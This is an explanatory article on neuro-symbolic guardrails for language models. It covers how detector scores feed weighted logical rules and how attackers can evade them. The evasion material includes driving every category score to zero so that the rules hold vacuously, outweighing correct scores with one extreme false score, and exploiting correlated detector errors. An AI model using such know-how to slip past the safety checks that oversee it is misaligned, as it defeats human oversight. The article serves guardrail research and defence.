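# Adversarial weaknesses of neuro-symbolic guardrails that reason over learned detectors

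## What is a neuro-symbolic guardrail, and what does it take on trust?

A guardrail is a separate system that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model, usually a large language model, and blocks whatever breaks a policy. The policy may cover anything from instructions for self-harm to the disclosure of private data. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail more generally as an algorithm that takes the model's inputs and outputs and determines whether, and how, to act on the risks in them. It may, for instance, stop a request or change the reply.

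Guardrails work alongside the model's own safety training, so a user gets forbidden content from a chatbot only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model produces the harmful answer. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety measures), measures the guardrail's failures separately from the attack's overall success. Its attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer, and its "pass guardrail rate" is the share that the guardrail wrongly lets through. The distinction matters when comparing guardrails, since a low attack success rate can come mostly from the model's safety training even when the guardrail is weak.

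Many guardrails are single neural networks that read a text and return a verdict. In a neuro-symbolic guardrail, neural networks called detectors first process the raw text or image and score how likely it is to fall in a category or show some feature. A logical layer then applies explicit rules to the scores and returns the verdict. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern under the label "Neuro|Symbolic", from a taxonomy Henry Kautz proposed in 2020. In this pattern, networks turn non-symbolic input such as an image into symbols, and a symbolic system reasons over them.

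### A message and a road sign

OpenAI's moderation service scores text in categories that include self-harm and the narrower self-harm/intent and self-harm/instructions. Each category is a concept, a human-readable fact that rules can refer to and whose truth a detector estimates. Suppose the detectors score a user's message to a chatbot at 0.8 for self-harm/intent but only 0.3 for self-harm. These scores conflict, because a message that expresses an intent to self-harm is about self-harm. A filter that treats the categories independently cannot use that fact. A logical layer can encode it as the rule self-harm/intent ⇒ self-harm, alongside another rule, self-harm ⇒ unsafe. R²-Guard (Kang and Li, 2024), a guardrail for language models, contains both direct rules, which link a category to the verdict, and indirect rules, which link categories to each other.

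*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) provides the image example, a photograph of a no-entry sign labelled with the attributes red, circle and slash. One network estimates the probability of each possible colour, shape and symbol. A probabilistic circuit, a graph of sums and products that represents a probability distribution, then computes which kind of sign best fits those estimates. The system separates perception from reasoning, as a neuro-symbolic guardrail does, but it is not a guardrail because it only identifies signs and doesn't block anything.

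In both cases the logical layer receives only scores, not the message or the photograph. If the colour network assigns a high probability to blue, the layer reasons from the premise that the colour is blue. The layer also depends on the detectors being accurate before anyone attacks them, and two concepts that look alike in a rule can rely on detectors of quite different quality. In its information for developers, OpenAI gives its moderation model 0.826 for self-harm/intent and 0.673 for self-harm/instructions on a measure of accuracy (the area under the precision-recall curve) where 1 is perfect.

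### Why people add rules

Kang and Li start from the relations between categories. Guardrail models learn from annotated examples, and some categories have few. When the designer writes down how a rare category relates to a common one, evidence for either can affect the verdict, even if the network never learned the connection in training.

Policies also change, and they differ from place to place. Dong and colleagues note that regulation varies between countries and that a company may need less strict privacy rules internally than in public. To make a single network follow a new policy, an operator generally has to collect new examples and retrain it, but with a logical layer the operator can edit a rule. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers share safety rules, following the example of computer security, where defenders have long shared detection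 rules for tools such as Snort and YARA. New rules can recombine concepts that already have detectors, but a new concept needs a new detector, which in GAVEL requires further training on new example sentences, typically hundreds of them.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) addresses policies for AI agents that are too complicated for one judgement because they combine conditions, exceptions and counts, and may apply to a transcript of many thousands of words. Small guardrail models lose accuracy on such policies, and large models used as judges are expensive and often give a different verdict when run again. SCOPE turns the written policy into a program in which small models answer narrow questions and ordinary Python code counts, compares and combines the answers. On four policy-enforcement tasks, it had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, and its verdicts hardly changed between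 repeated runs.

The last common reason for using a logical layer is that people can inspect its decisions. Rozenfeld and colleagues complain that a conventional detector may flag a text as hate speech without showing which part was responsible. A logical layer records which concepts counted as true and which rule fired. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide already recommends keeping category scores for audit trails and human review, and the rules add a record of how those scores led to the verdict. This record is most useful when the guardrail blocks something, because a reviewer can trace the block to a concept and check it. When a detector misses a harmful message, the record shows a low score and a valid deduction from it, much like the record of a harmless message.

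A guardrail can be easier to update, more consistent and easier to audit without being any harder to fool. Kang and Li also claim that the rules make a guardrail more robust to jailbreaks, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### Three ways of grounding

Before a guardrail can apply any rule, it has to determine from the raw input which concepts are true, and with what probability. This step is called grounding. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) traces the problem to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how abstract symbols connect to perceptual data. Guardrail designers have used three methods for grounding.

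The most direct approach is to train a classifier for each concept. The self-harm scores and the colour and shape probabilities above come from classifiers like this. Each one learns from labelled examples and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the rules take as input.

Another method asks a language model a question about each concept. The guardrail in *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability of a concept from the relative probability that a model assigns to the words "True" and "False". SCOPE also uses questions, but its small models return only a label, usually yes or no, and its code chooses which part of the transcript each question covers. The models do not receive the policy, so each question must include its own definitions and exceptions. With this method, a designer can add a concept by writing a sentence. However, a label alone discards the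 model's uncertainty, so the code cannot distinguish a doubtful yes from a confident one.

The third method reads concepts from inside the protected language model. As the model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about what the text concerns. GAVEL trains a classifier to recognise "cognitive elements", such as making a threat or asking for personal information, in the activations behind each word or part of a word the model generates. Boolean rules then combine the elements that have appeared in the conversation. Under one rule, the system refuses if the model is creating content and that content directs someone to click a link, grant access or hand over personal details, a combination typical of phishing. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier on one element at a time, yet it found several elements active at the same point in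 54% of the malicious dialogues it detected. This is some evidence that separately learned concepts can be combined.

Activations are appealing because a harmful idea may produce similar ones however a user phrases it. But they still depend on the user's text, so an attacker who controls the text has some influence over them. The concepts can also be less specific than their names suggest, so a formula may be explicit even though the meaning of its terms is vague. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Of 8,192 features in a small Llama model, 473 were active often enough to be useful, and 134 of those responded to meaningful content instead of punctuation or stock phrases. The paper used a threshold to turn each of the 134 into a true-or-false predicate,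 and every one responded strongly to more than one category of harm. The best rule, which blocks a prompt when at least eight features are active on the same token, flagged 78.8% of harmful prompts and 21.6% of harmless ones.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model states what an attacker knows and can change. In the threat model that suits these systems, the attacker controls the input and sometimes part of the training data, but never the rules. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "evasion" for changing a finished system's input to get a wrong output. Poisoning is tampering with the system during training, for instance by altering examples or their labels. A backdoor attack combines the two, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents it to the finished system, which behaves normally when the pattern is absent.

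Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, write the restriction out. A system receives an image x, in some tasks a piece of context c, and a set of rules K. At the moment of attack, the attacker can replace x with an altered image τ(x) while c and K stay as they were:

(x, c, K) → (τ(x), c, K)

An attacker can affect the verdict only through the concepts that the network extracts from τ(x). This assumption favors the defender, since real operators can also make mistakes in their rules or lose control of the server that holds them. But it makes it possible to study whether the rules help. If an attacker could delete the rule self-harm ⇒ unsafe, the attack would not show whether that rule had helped.

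Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as getting the system to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. For a guardrail whose only verdicts are safe and unsafe, the two goals are the same at the output, because an unsafe message has only one wrong verdict. They still differ inside the system, where several combinations of false concepts may lead to "safe" and others may not.

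The attacker's knowledge of the system matters as much. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the network's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the results, though NIST reports that recent methods often succeed against image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box attacks test a system more severely, while black-box results are more relevant to what an ordinary user of a commercial service could do.

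Researchers can test a defence with fixed attacks, which existed before it and are run unchanged, or with adaptive attacks, which take that particular defence into account. NIST describes a long record of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones; in one study it cites, adaptive attacks defeated 13 defences. An adaptive attacker facing a neuro-symbolic guardrail would know which concepts the rules connect and would try to change the relevant scores together. High detection rates against fixed attacks don't show how well the guardrail would detect such an attack.

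Finally, images and text give the attacker different room to move. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so researchers can define a small change exactly. Chen and Zhao let the attacker choose any altered image x̃ with

‖x̃ − x‖ₚ ≤ ℓ

where the left side measures the distance between the two images and ℓ is the attacker's budget. With p = ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ℓ. Within a small budget a person sees the same road sign. Text has no equivalent of a slightly altered word, and a rewritten message has to keep its meaning to be of use to the attacker. Some text attacks append strings that an optimisation program has found, often unreadable ones. Others employ a second language model to rephrase the whole request in fluent prose. Wang and colleagues point out that a filter for improbable text catches the unreadable kind but has little to offer against readable attacks. For the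 same reason, a guarantee that covers every image within a distance ℓ does not carry over to paraphrases.

### Two expectations

Some researchers expect rules to catch contradictions between detectors. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a rectangular speed-limit sign that a network mistakes for a stop sign. A second detector looks for octagons and finds none. Since stop signs are octagonal, the two outputs conflict, and the system can detect this and try to correct the first network. The attacker therefore has to fool both detectors in a consistent way. Gürel and colleagues suggest building the octagon detector with a different technique, so that a single alteration should be less likely to defeat both. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) extends the approach to vehicles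 with several sensors, where a reasoning system would check what each sensor detects against the others and against basic physics. Its case studies are early feasibility tests.

Others expect the rules to reason from false premises just as they would from true ones. Logic guarantees only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and a fooled detector supplies false ones. Chen and Zhao formalize this view for their road-sign system. They prove that an attack can shift the final class probabilities by no more than it shifts the attribute probabilities, and conclude that the robustness of the whole system depends only on the attribute network. The reasoning step therefore cannot magnify an error, but the theorem does not show that this step will correct one. Corallo and colleagues add that a neuro-symbolic model can satisfy all its rules while relying on the wrong concepts, a failure known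 as a reasoning shortcut, and that an attacker might exploit this to make the model appear consistent.

The two expectations differ on which scores the attacker can move at once. Suppose an altered message lowers the self-harm score but leaves self-harm/intent at 0.8. The indirect rule then conflicts with the scores, which gives the guardrail evidence that something is wrong. If the same alteration lowers all the self-harm scores together, every rule holds, and the message's scores look like those of a harmless message.

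## How does the logic turn detector scores into a verdict?

R²-Guard's detectors give each message one score per category and another for the verdict "unsafe" itself. The logical layer reconciles any conflicts by using weighted rules to combine these scores into a revised probability that the message is unsafe. In their robustness tests, Kang and Li count a message as flagged when this probability exceeds 0.5.

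### The categories and the rules

The final version of *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) lists 52 rules over 35 categories. The categories come from four existing moderation systems: 11 from OpenAI's service, 12 from Nvidia's Aegis, and 6 each from Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's Perspective. A fifth detector, ToxicChat-T5, has no category of its own in the rules.

Each category has one direct rule, such as self-harm ⇒ unsafe. The other 17 rules are indirect, and in most of them a narrow category implies a broader one. Threatening hate speech is hate speech, for example, and sexual content about minors is sexual content. Some are only rough generalisations. One rule for Aegis's categories is that criminal planning implies violence, which is wrong for tax fraud. Two rules make categories exclude each other, though real messages can easily break either one. A message that expresses an intent to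 self-harm should not also count as self-harm instructions, and a message in LlamaGuard's self-harm category should not also fall under sexual content.

All 17 indirect rules connect categories scored by the same system. OpenAI, LlamaGuard and Aegis each have a self-harm category, but no rule checks one system's score against another's. R²-Guard therefore lacks the cross-checks between differently built detectors that Gürel and colleagues proposed. It combines scores from different systems only in the verdict, through the direct rules.

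### Worlds and weights

Strict logic works poorly with rules that are only mostly true, and worse with contradictory ones, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) proposed a softer scheme, which R²-Guard uses. It assigns a probability to each possible world, meaning each way of making every concept true or false. With 35 categories and a verdict, there are 2³⁶ worlds, about 69 billion. A world that breaks a rule is impossible in strict logic but only less probable in a Markov logic network. Other things being equal, breaking a rule of weight w makes a world eʷ times less probable, or about 148 times for a weight of 5.

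An implication such as self-harm ⇒ unsafe is false only in worlds where self-harm is true and unsafe is false. In worlds where self-harm is false, the rule holds under either verdict, so it doesn't favor one over the other.

R²-Guard gives each world μ a value that combines the detectors' scores with the rules:

F(μ) = ∏ᵢ [pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(Σⱼ wⱼ·sⱼ(μ))

Here μᵢ is 1 if concept i is true in that world and 0 if it is false, and pᵢ is the detector's score for the concept. The product therefore contains pᵢ for every true concept and 1 − pᵢ for every false one. Kang and Li call this part the data-driven likelihood. In the exponential, sⱼ(μ) is 1 if the world satisfies rule j and 0 otherwise, so the exponent adds up the weights of the satisfied rules. The final probability is the share of the total value that belongs to worlds where the verdict is "unsafe":

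P(unsafe) = (sum of F over worlds where unsafe is true) ÷ (sum of F over all worlds)

The paper illustrates this with a short story about a woman who wakes up beside a stranger after drinking and now wants to hurt herself. The detectors score it at 0.32 for self-harm, 0.42 for self-harm/intent, 0.45 for sexual content and 0.48 for unsafe. All four scores are below 0.5, so a filter that checked each one separately would let the story through. The Markov logic network raises the probability of unsafe from 0.48 to 0.63 because several moderate scores support the same verdict.

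The rules can raise the probability in this way, but they can never push it below the detector's own score for "unsafe", provided the direct rules have positive weights. Changing only the verdict from safe to unsafe in any world satisfies every direct rule, because each ends in "unsafe", and doesn't affect the indirect rules. The total weight of the satisfied rules therefore never falls. A message whose "unsafe" score exceeds 0.5 will be flagged whatever the category detectors report, so an attacker has to lower that score as well as the category scores.

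### A worked example with three variables

In a small example model, c and d are two categories, such as self-harm and self-harm/intent, and u is the verdict "unsafe". The rules c ⇒ u and d ⇒ c both have weight 5, and the detector's score for u is 0.4. The table gives the value of each of the eight worlds for three pairs of scores for c and d. All values are divided by e¹⁰, which leaves the final ratios unchanged, so a world that breaks one rule has a factor of e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067.

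| World (true concepts) | Rule broken | c = 0.9, d = 0.9 | c = 0.1, d = 0.9 | c = 0.1, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, d, u | none | 0.3240 | 0.0360 | 0.0040 |
| c, u | none | 0.0360 | 0.0040 | 0.0360 |
| d, u | d ⇒ c | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| u | none | 0.0040 | 0.0360 | 0.3240 |
| **Sum, u true** | | **0.3642** | **0.0782** | **0.3642** |
| c, d | c ⇒ u | 0.0033 | 0.0004 | 0.0000 |
| c | c ⇒ u | 0.0004 | 0.0000 | 0.0004 |
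| d | d ⇒ c | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0004 |
| no concept | none | 0.0060 | 0.0540 | 0.4860 |
| **Sum, u false** | | **0.0100** | **0.0577** | **0.4868** |
| **P(unsafe)** | | **0.97** | **0.58** | **0.43** |

(Entries are rounded, so a column may differ from its sum in the last digit.)

With both category scores at 0.9, almost every safe world breaks a rule, and P(unsafe) is 0.3642 ÷ (0.3642 + 0.0100), or about 0.97. If an attacker pushes c down to 0.1 but leaves d alone, the most likely combination based on the scores alone is d without c, which the rule d ⇒ c makes improbable. Much of the remaining value lies in worlds where c and d are both true. P(unsafe) is then 0.0782 ÷ (0.0782 + 0.0577), or about 0.58, so the guardrail still flags the message. Without the rule d ⇒ c, the same scores would give about 0.43 and the message would pass.

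If the attacker pushes both c and d to 0.1, the world where every concept is false has the largest value, and it breaks no rule. The result is 0.3642 ÷ (0.3642 + 0.4868), about 0.43, which is only slightly above the detector's original score of 0.4 for u. That score is also a neural network's output, computed from text the attacker controls. It stays fixed in this example, but a real attack could lower it too.

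Even when the rule helps, the size of the change matters. With d still at 0.9, P(unsafe) drops below 0.5 once c falls below about 0.05, so the attacker needs to fool only one category detector but has to fool it more thoroughly. Bounds on how far an attack can move each score are therefore central to any guarantee for a guardrail like this.

The example also leaves out something that R²-Guard has. In the real system every category has its own direct rule, so d would imply u directly. Adding d ⇒ u, again with weight 5, changes what the indirect rule does:

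| Detector scores | c ⇒ u, d ⇒ u | c ⇒ u, d ⇒ u, d ⇒ c |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9, d = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| c = 0.1, d = 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| c = 0.001, d = 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| c = 0.1, d = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

With the two direct rules alone, a high score for d is enough to flag the message. The indirect rule d ⇒ c weakens that evidence, because it also implies that d is false if c is false. When the scores conflict, the calculation can raise the probability of c or lower that of d, and the more extreme score has more influence. At c = 0.001, the incorrect score for c outweighs the correct score for d and the message passes, so adding an indirect rule does not always help the defender. R²-Guard has many more categories, so in practice other scores might still flag the message.

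The same mechanism also helps when nobody is attacking, because the indirect rule discounts a detector's isolated alarm about a harmless message if the score for the broader category is low.

### The circuit version

Each additional concept doubles the number of possible worlds, so summing over all of them soon becomes impractical. Kang and Li therefore built a second version of the logical layer as a probabilistic circuit. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes such circuits as a kind of neural network with three types of node. The nodes at the bottom hold simple distributions over one or a few variables. Product nodes above them multiply their inputs, and sum nodes compute weighted sums of theirs, using non-negative weights.

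Two conditions on the structure make the circuit fast. The inputs to a product node must concern separate variables ("decomposability"), and the inputs to a sum node must all concern the same variables ("smoothness"). Finding the probability of one variable means summing over every value of the others. When both conditions hold, that sum can move down through the product and sum nodes to the bottom nodes, where each node for a single variable that is being summed out becomes the number 1. One pass through the circuit then gives the exact answer, in time proportional to the number of connections. However, Peharz explains that some distributions need an impractically large circuit.

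R²-Guard keeps its circuit small by using an algorithm called spectral clustering to group related categories, such as those about self-harm and those about sex. The system runs a small Markov logic network on one cluster together with the verdict, then uses the resulting probability of "unsafe" as the verdict's starting score for the next cluster, and so on through all the clusters. With three self-harm categories and two sexual ones, a single network would have 2⁶ = 64 worlds to sum, while two small networks have 2⁴ + 2³ = 24. The computation still grows exponentially with the size of a cluster, but no longer with the total number of categories.

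If no rule links one cluster to another, this procedure gives the same answer as the full sum, because the clusters' sums multiply once the verdict is fixed. If a rule does link two clusters, neither small network can include it, so the result is an approximation. For the story about the woman who wants to hurt herself, the circuit gives 0.65 instead of 0.63.

The reasoning step took an average of 0.0062 seconds per message with the circuit and 0.1123 with the full network, and the two were equally accurate. The accuracy Kang and Li report beside these times comes from their first version, from July 2024, which had fewer detectors, so the times probably do too. Either way, the logic takes little time compared with the detectors. LlamaGuard alone takes 1.34 seconds per message, and the whole guardrail with the circuit takes 1.35.

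### Where the weights come from

The designers write the rules by hand, but a learning procedure sets the weights. Kang and Li offer two such procedures. One of them, "real learning", runs the detectors on actual messages that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and adjusts the weights until the guardrail's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

"Pseudo-learning" needs no messages, which saves the cost of annotation. A program draws random scores for the categories and discards any draw that contradicts an implication, such as one with self-harm/instructions above 0.5 and self-harm below it. It labels each remaining draw unsafe if any category exceeds 0.5, then fits the weights to these artificial labels. However, an attacker who fools the detector for a broad category but not the one for a narrower category inside it produces the same kind of contradiction that the program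 discards, so the weights are never fitted to such cases.

The two methods performed about equally well on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, two collections of labelled text, in the first version of Kang and Li's paper. In the final version, real learning performed better, and both methods beat a fixed weight of 1 for every rule. Real learning also tended to give larger weights where two categories were more strongly correlated in the data (a correlation of 0.80 across rules for five categories).

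The exact weights seem to matter little once they are large enough. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Kang and Li gave every rule the same weight and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. A weight of 3 gave 0.897, 5 gave 0.922, 10 gave 0.931 and 1,000 gave 0.928, while pseudo-learning, whose weights averaged 5.57, gave 0.927. A weight of 1,000 makes a rule practically impossible to break. Making the rules that strict in the three-variable example (with c ⇒ u and d ⇒ c) also leaves the results for the attacked messages at 0.58 and 0.43, because a heavier rule cannot make up for a false detector score.

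### What the rules add without an attacker

The accuracy measure in these comparisons is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guardrail flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds in one number. *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) gives the baseline for random guessing as the share of positive cases in the data, which here are the unsafe messages.

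AUPRC depends only on how the guardrail ranks messages. If the rules raised every message's probability without changing the order, AUPRC would stay the same, but a guardrail with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would flag more messages, both unsafe and harmless. A rise from 0.48 to 0.63 for one unsafe story therefore does not alone show that the guardrail is better at separating unsafe messages from harmless ones.

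Kang and Li compared R²-Guard, across six datasets, with an ensemble of the same detectors that took the highest category score. The ensemble averaged 0.833. Direct rules raised the average to 0.841, and direct and indirect rules together raised it to 0.882 in the circuit version. Direct rules alone did slightly worse than the ensemble on three of the six datasets, so most of the benefit came from adding the relations between categories. Discounting isolated false alarms may be part of the reason. A logic tensor network, which adds logic in a different form by approximating "and" and "or" with multiplication and addition, averaged only 0.835.

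Nearly half of the total gain comes from one dataset, TwinSafety, where AUPRC rose from 0.642 to 0.780. Kang and Li built it as a stress test. Its prompts come in pairs that differ by a few words but have different meanings, such as a question about killing everyone with knives in a video game and the same question about a village. On the other five datasets, average AUPRC rose from 0.871 to 0.902, a smaller but consistent improvement.

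These averages don't show which kinds of unsafe message benefited. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. This is a problem for R²-Guard because one of the main arguments for its rules was that they would help with rare categories.

One result from the ablation, which removes parts of the system in turn, is hard to reconcile with the formula. With only indirect rules, average AUPRC fell to 0.436, and on OpenAI's dataset it fell to 0.275. Kang and Li explain that indirect rules do not connect to the verdict. But by their formula, P(unsafe) should then equal the detector's own score for "unsafe", as it should when every rule has a weight of zero. The zero-weight test on OpenAI's dataset gave 0.854. The two experiments must have handled the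 "unsafe" score differently, so it is unclear how much of R²-Guard's accuracy comes from that score and how much from the rules.

The choice of detectors also makes a large difference. In another comparison, Kang and Li tested all seven combinations of OpenAI's service, LlamaGuard and Perspective, and the rules improved every one. With Perspective alone, the rules raised AUPRC only from 0.778 to 0.788, while with all three they raised it from 0.873 to 0.924. Perspective with the rules still scored well below OpenAI's detectors without them (0.870).

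## When do rules catch a fooled detector, and when do they repeat its mistake?

The logical layer receives only scores, so it can detect when two detector outputs conflict, but not when an output is false yet consistent with everything else. A conflict is only sometimes a sign that an output is false.

### Two digits that add up to five

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) works through an early example with two images of handwritten digits. A rule requires each digit to lie between 1 and 4 and the two to add up to 5, so the system may answer only (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) or (4, 1). The true digits are 1 and 4. For the first image, the network gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and 2 a probability of 0.1. The second image is hard to read, and the network gives each digit about 0.25, with 4 very slightly ahead. The system answers (1, 4) with or without the rule, but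 the rule raises the joint probability of that answer from about 0.23 to about 0.9.

Then an attacker alters the first image so that its two probabilities swap, and 2 gets 0.9. Without the rule, the system answers (2, 4), which has one wrong digit. That answer breaks the rule, so the system with the rule picks an allowed pair instead, (2, 3), with a probability of about 0.9. Both digits are now wrong, although the attacker changed only one image and the rule is true.

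The rule detected a conflict here but resolved it the wrong way because the evidence from the second image was so weak. Suppose the network had instead given 4 a probability of 0.97 in the second image and each other digit 0.01. The pair (1, 4) would then have a weight of 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097, against 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for (2, 3), and the rule would restore the correct answer, giving it a probability of about 0.92. Since the attack made 2 nine times as probable as 1, the rule corrects the mistake only if the network makes 4 more than nine times as probable as 3 in the second image.

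Teso concludes that protecting one network is not enough, because any network that feeds the rules can corrupt the others' answers. Knowing the rules might also help an attacker find a small change that produces a chosen output. Teso's example is a thought experiment with invented probabilities. Teso calls it a toy but expects the effect to carry over to neural versions of Markov logic. The same effect appeared in the three-variable guardrail example, where a sufficiently extreme false score for c outweighed the correct score for d.

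### The message with no true category

In the digit example, the attacker cannot make the system answer that there are no digits. Similarly, every road sign has some colour, so an attacker who suppresses red has to substitute another colour, which may not match the sign's shape. But a message doesn't have to belong to any of a guardrail's categories, since most messages are harmless and belong to none.

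This gives the attacker a simple goal, which is to make every detector report nothing harmful. A rule "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false, which logicians call vacuous truth. If every category is false, then every rule that starts from a category holds vacuously. A finding of "nothing harmful here" is therefore always consistent with these rules, even for a harmful message that has fooled all the detectors.

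That argument rests on the form of the rules, not an experiment, but it is easy to check against the list that Kang and Li published for R²-Guard. Every rule starts from a category, and the two that make categories mutually exclusive fail only when both categories are true. No rule requires any category to be true, so the world in which all 35 are false satisfies every rule.

If all 35 category scores were exactly zero, R²-Guard's rules would favour neither "safe" nor "unsafe". They would cancel out of the formula, and P(unsafe) would equal the detector's own score for "unsafe", so the guardrail would be as hard to fool as the network that produces that score.

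Trying to close the gap with a rule such as "if a message is unsafe, at least one category is true" would backfire, because when every category is false, the rule would push the verdict towards "safe". A more promising rule would infer from another sign of danger, such as a request for instructions, that at least one category applies. But the system needs a detector for that sign too, and if the attacker suppresses that detector, the new rule also holds vacuously.

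Neural networks can also satisfy rules vacuously when nobody is attacking them. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing methods for training networks on logical rules tend to have this result. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) illustrates the problem with a digit classifier that gets no labelled examples of the digit 6. It has to learn the digit from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The classifier can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in a rotated image, but then it learns nothing from the rule about what a 6 looks like.

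### How hard is it to move every score?

Kang and Li argue the opposite, that R²-Guard resists jailbreaks because an attacker must lower the unsafe score and also keep the category scores consistent with the rules.

The second part of that task takes no extra effort once all the category scores are low, because the all-false world obeys every rule. It matters when the attacker can lower only some scores, such as self-harm but not self-harm/intent. The first part can be a real obstacle, but it isn't unique to rules, since an ensemble that takes the highest category score also forces the attacker to lower every score. R²-Guard requires somewhat more than such an ensemble, because several moderate scores can add up to a high probability.

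There is good evidence that ordinary attacks produce contradictions. Sheatsley (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, studied classifiers for network intrusions and phishing, where known relations between features limit what a realistic input can look like. Up to 82% of the examples produced by standard attacks broke those relations, and enforcing the relations raised accuracy by up to 34%. Attackers could produce examples that obeyed the relations, but this was far more difficult. These constraints apply to features of the input, whereas a guardrail's rules apply to what neural networks infer from the input. For image classifiers that assign several labels at once, *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) reports that attacks escaped consistency checks when their false labels respected the known relations between labels.

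How much effort an attack takes depends on whether the detectors fail together. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) analyzes vision models with several outputs theoretically. Attacking all the outputs at once becomes harder as their number grows, especially if they are weakly correlated. The added difficulty disappears only if they are perfectly correlated.

A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose two detectors each miss a share q of attacked messages, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then both miss the same message with probability

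q² + ρ·q(1 − q)

If each detector misses 10% of the messages (q = 0.1) and the misses are independent, 1% of the messages get past both detectors. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. With a correlation of 1, 10% do, so the second detector adds nothing.

Detectors can fail together even when they are separate networks. Chen and Zhao gave each attribute of a traffic sign its own small network and attacked one attribute at a time, but accuracy on the other attributes also dropped significantly. They suspect that the training data caused this. Every diamond-shaped sign in their collection was white, for example, so the colour network may have learned to recognise white partly from the diamond shape. After they trained the networks on attacked images too, attacking one attribute reduced accuracy on the others much less.

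Large language models also share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after adjusting for accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These models were not under attack, and a short list of options makes identical mistakes more likely than free text would. But the result shows that a group can gain little from its members' knowledge when they tend to make the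 same mistakes.

An attacker can also search for a property that all the detectors share. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites older research on combined classifiers, which found that targeting such a property defeats the whole group with the effort needed to defeat one member. The paper adds that researchers have combined safeguards for language models without measuring how much the safeguards' errors differ.

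One weakness of R²-Guard's indirect rules is that they never compare scores from different detector systems. They compare one system's scores for related categories, which are the scores most likely to rise and fall together. LlamaGuard, for instance, is a single fine-tuned language model, so a rewording that misleads it about one category may well mislead it about a related one.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses contradictions that two models have in common to calculate the minimum rate at which both are wrong, without needing the correct answers or assuming that the errors are independent. Like a guardrail's rules, the method misses shared errors that are internally consistent, because they produce no contradictions.

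### What the circuit theorem proves

Chen and Zhao's theorem guarantees that the reasoning step in their road-sign classifier cannot magnify an error in the attribute probabilities, and the proof is short. The classifier computes the probability of a sign y as an average over all combinations a of colour, shape and symbol:

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · P(y | a)

The attribute networks supply P(a | x), the weight of each attribute combination a given the image x. The circuit supplies P(y | a), the probability of each sign y given that combination. An attacker who replaces x with x̃ changes the weights but not P(y | a).

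The theorem measures change by total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If the probability of red falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and that of blue rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the distance is 0.7. By the formula above, the probability of sign y can change by at most the sum of |P(a | x) − P(a | x̃)| · P(y | a) over all combinations. Adding up these limits for all the signs makes the circuit's part disappear, because for each combination the probabilities P(y | a) sum to 1. Only the change in the weights is left:

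TV(signs) ≤ TV(attribute combinations) ≤ TV(colour) + TV(shape) + TV(symbol)

An attack that moves 0.7 of the probability from red to blue can therefore move at most 0.7 from one sign to others. Chen and Zhao state the result as an average over all original images, using the worst altered version of each within the attacker's budget.

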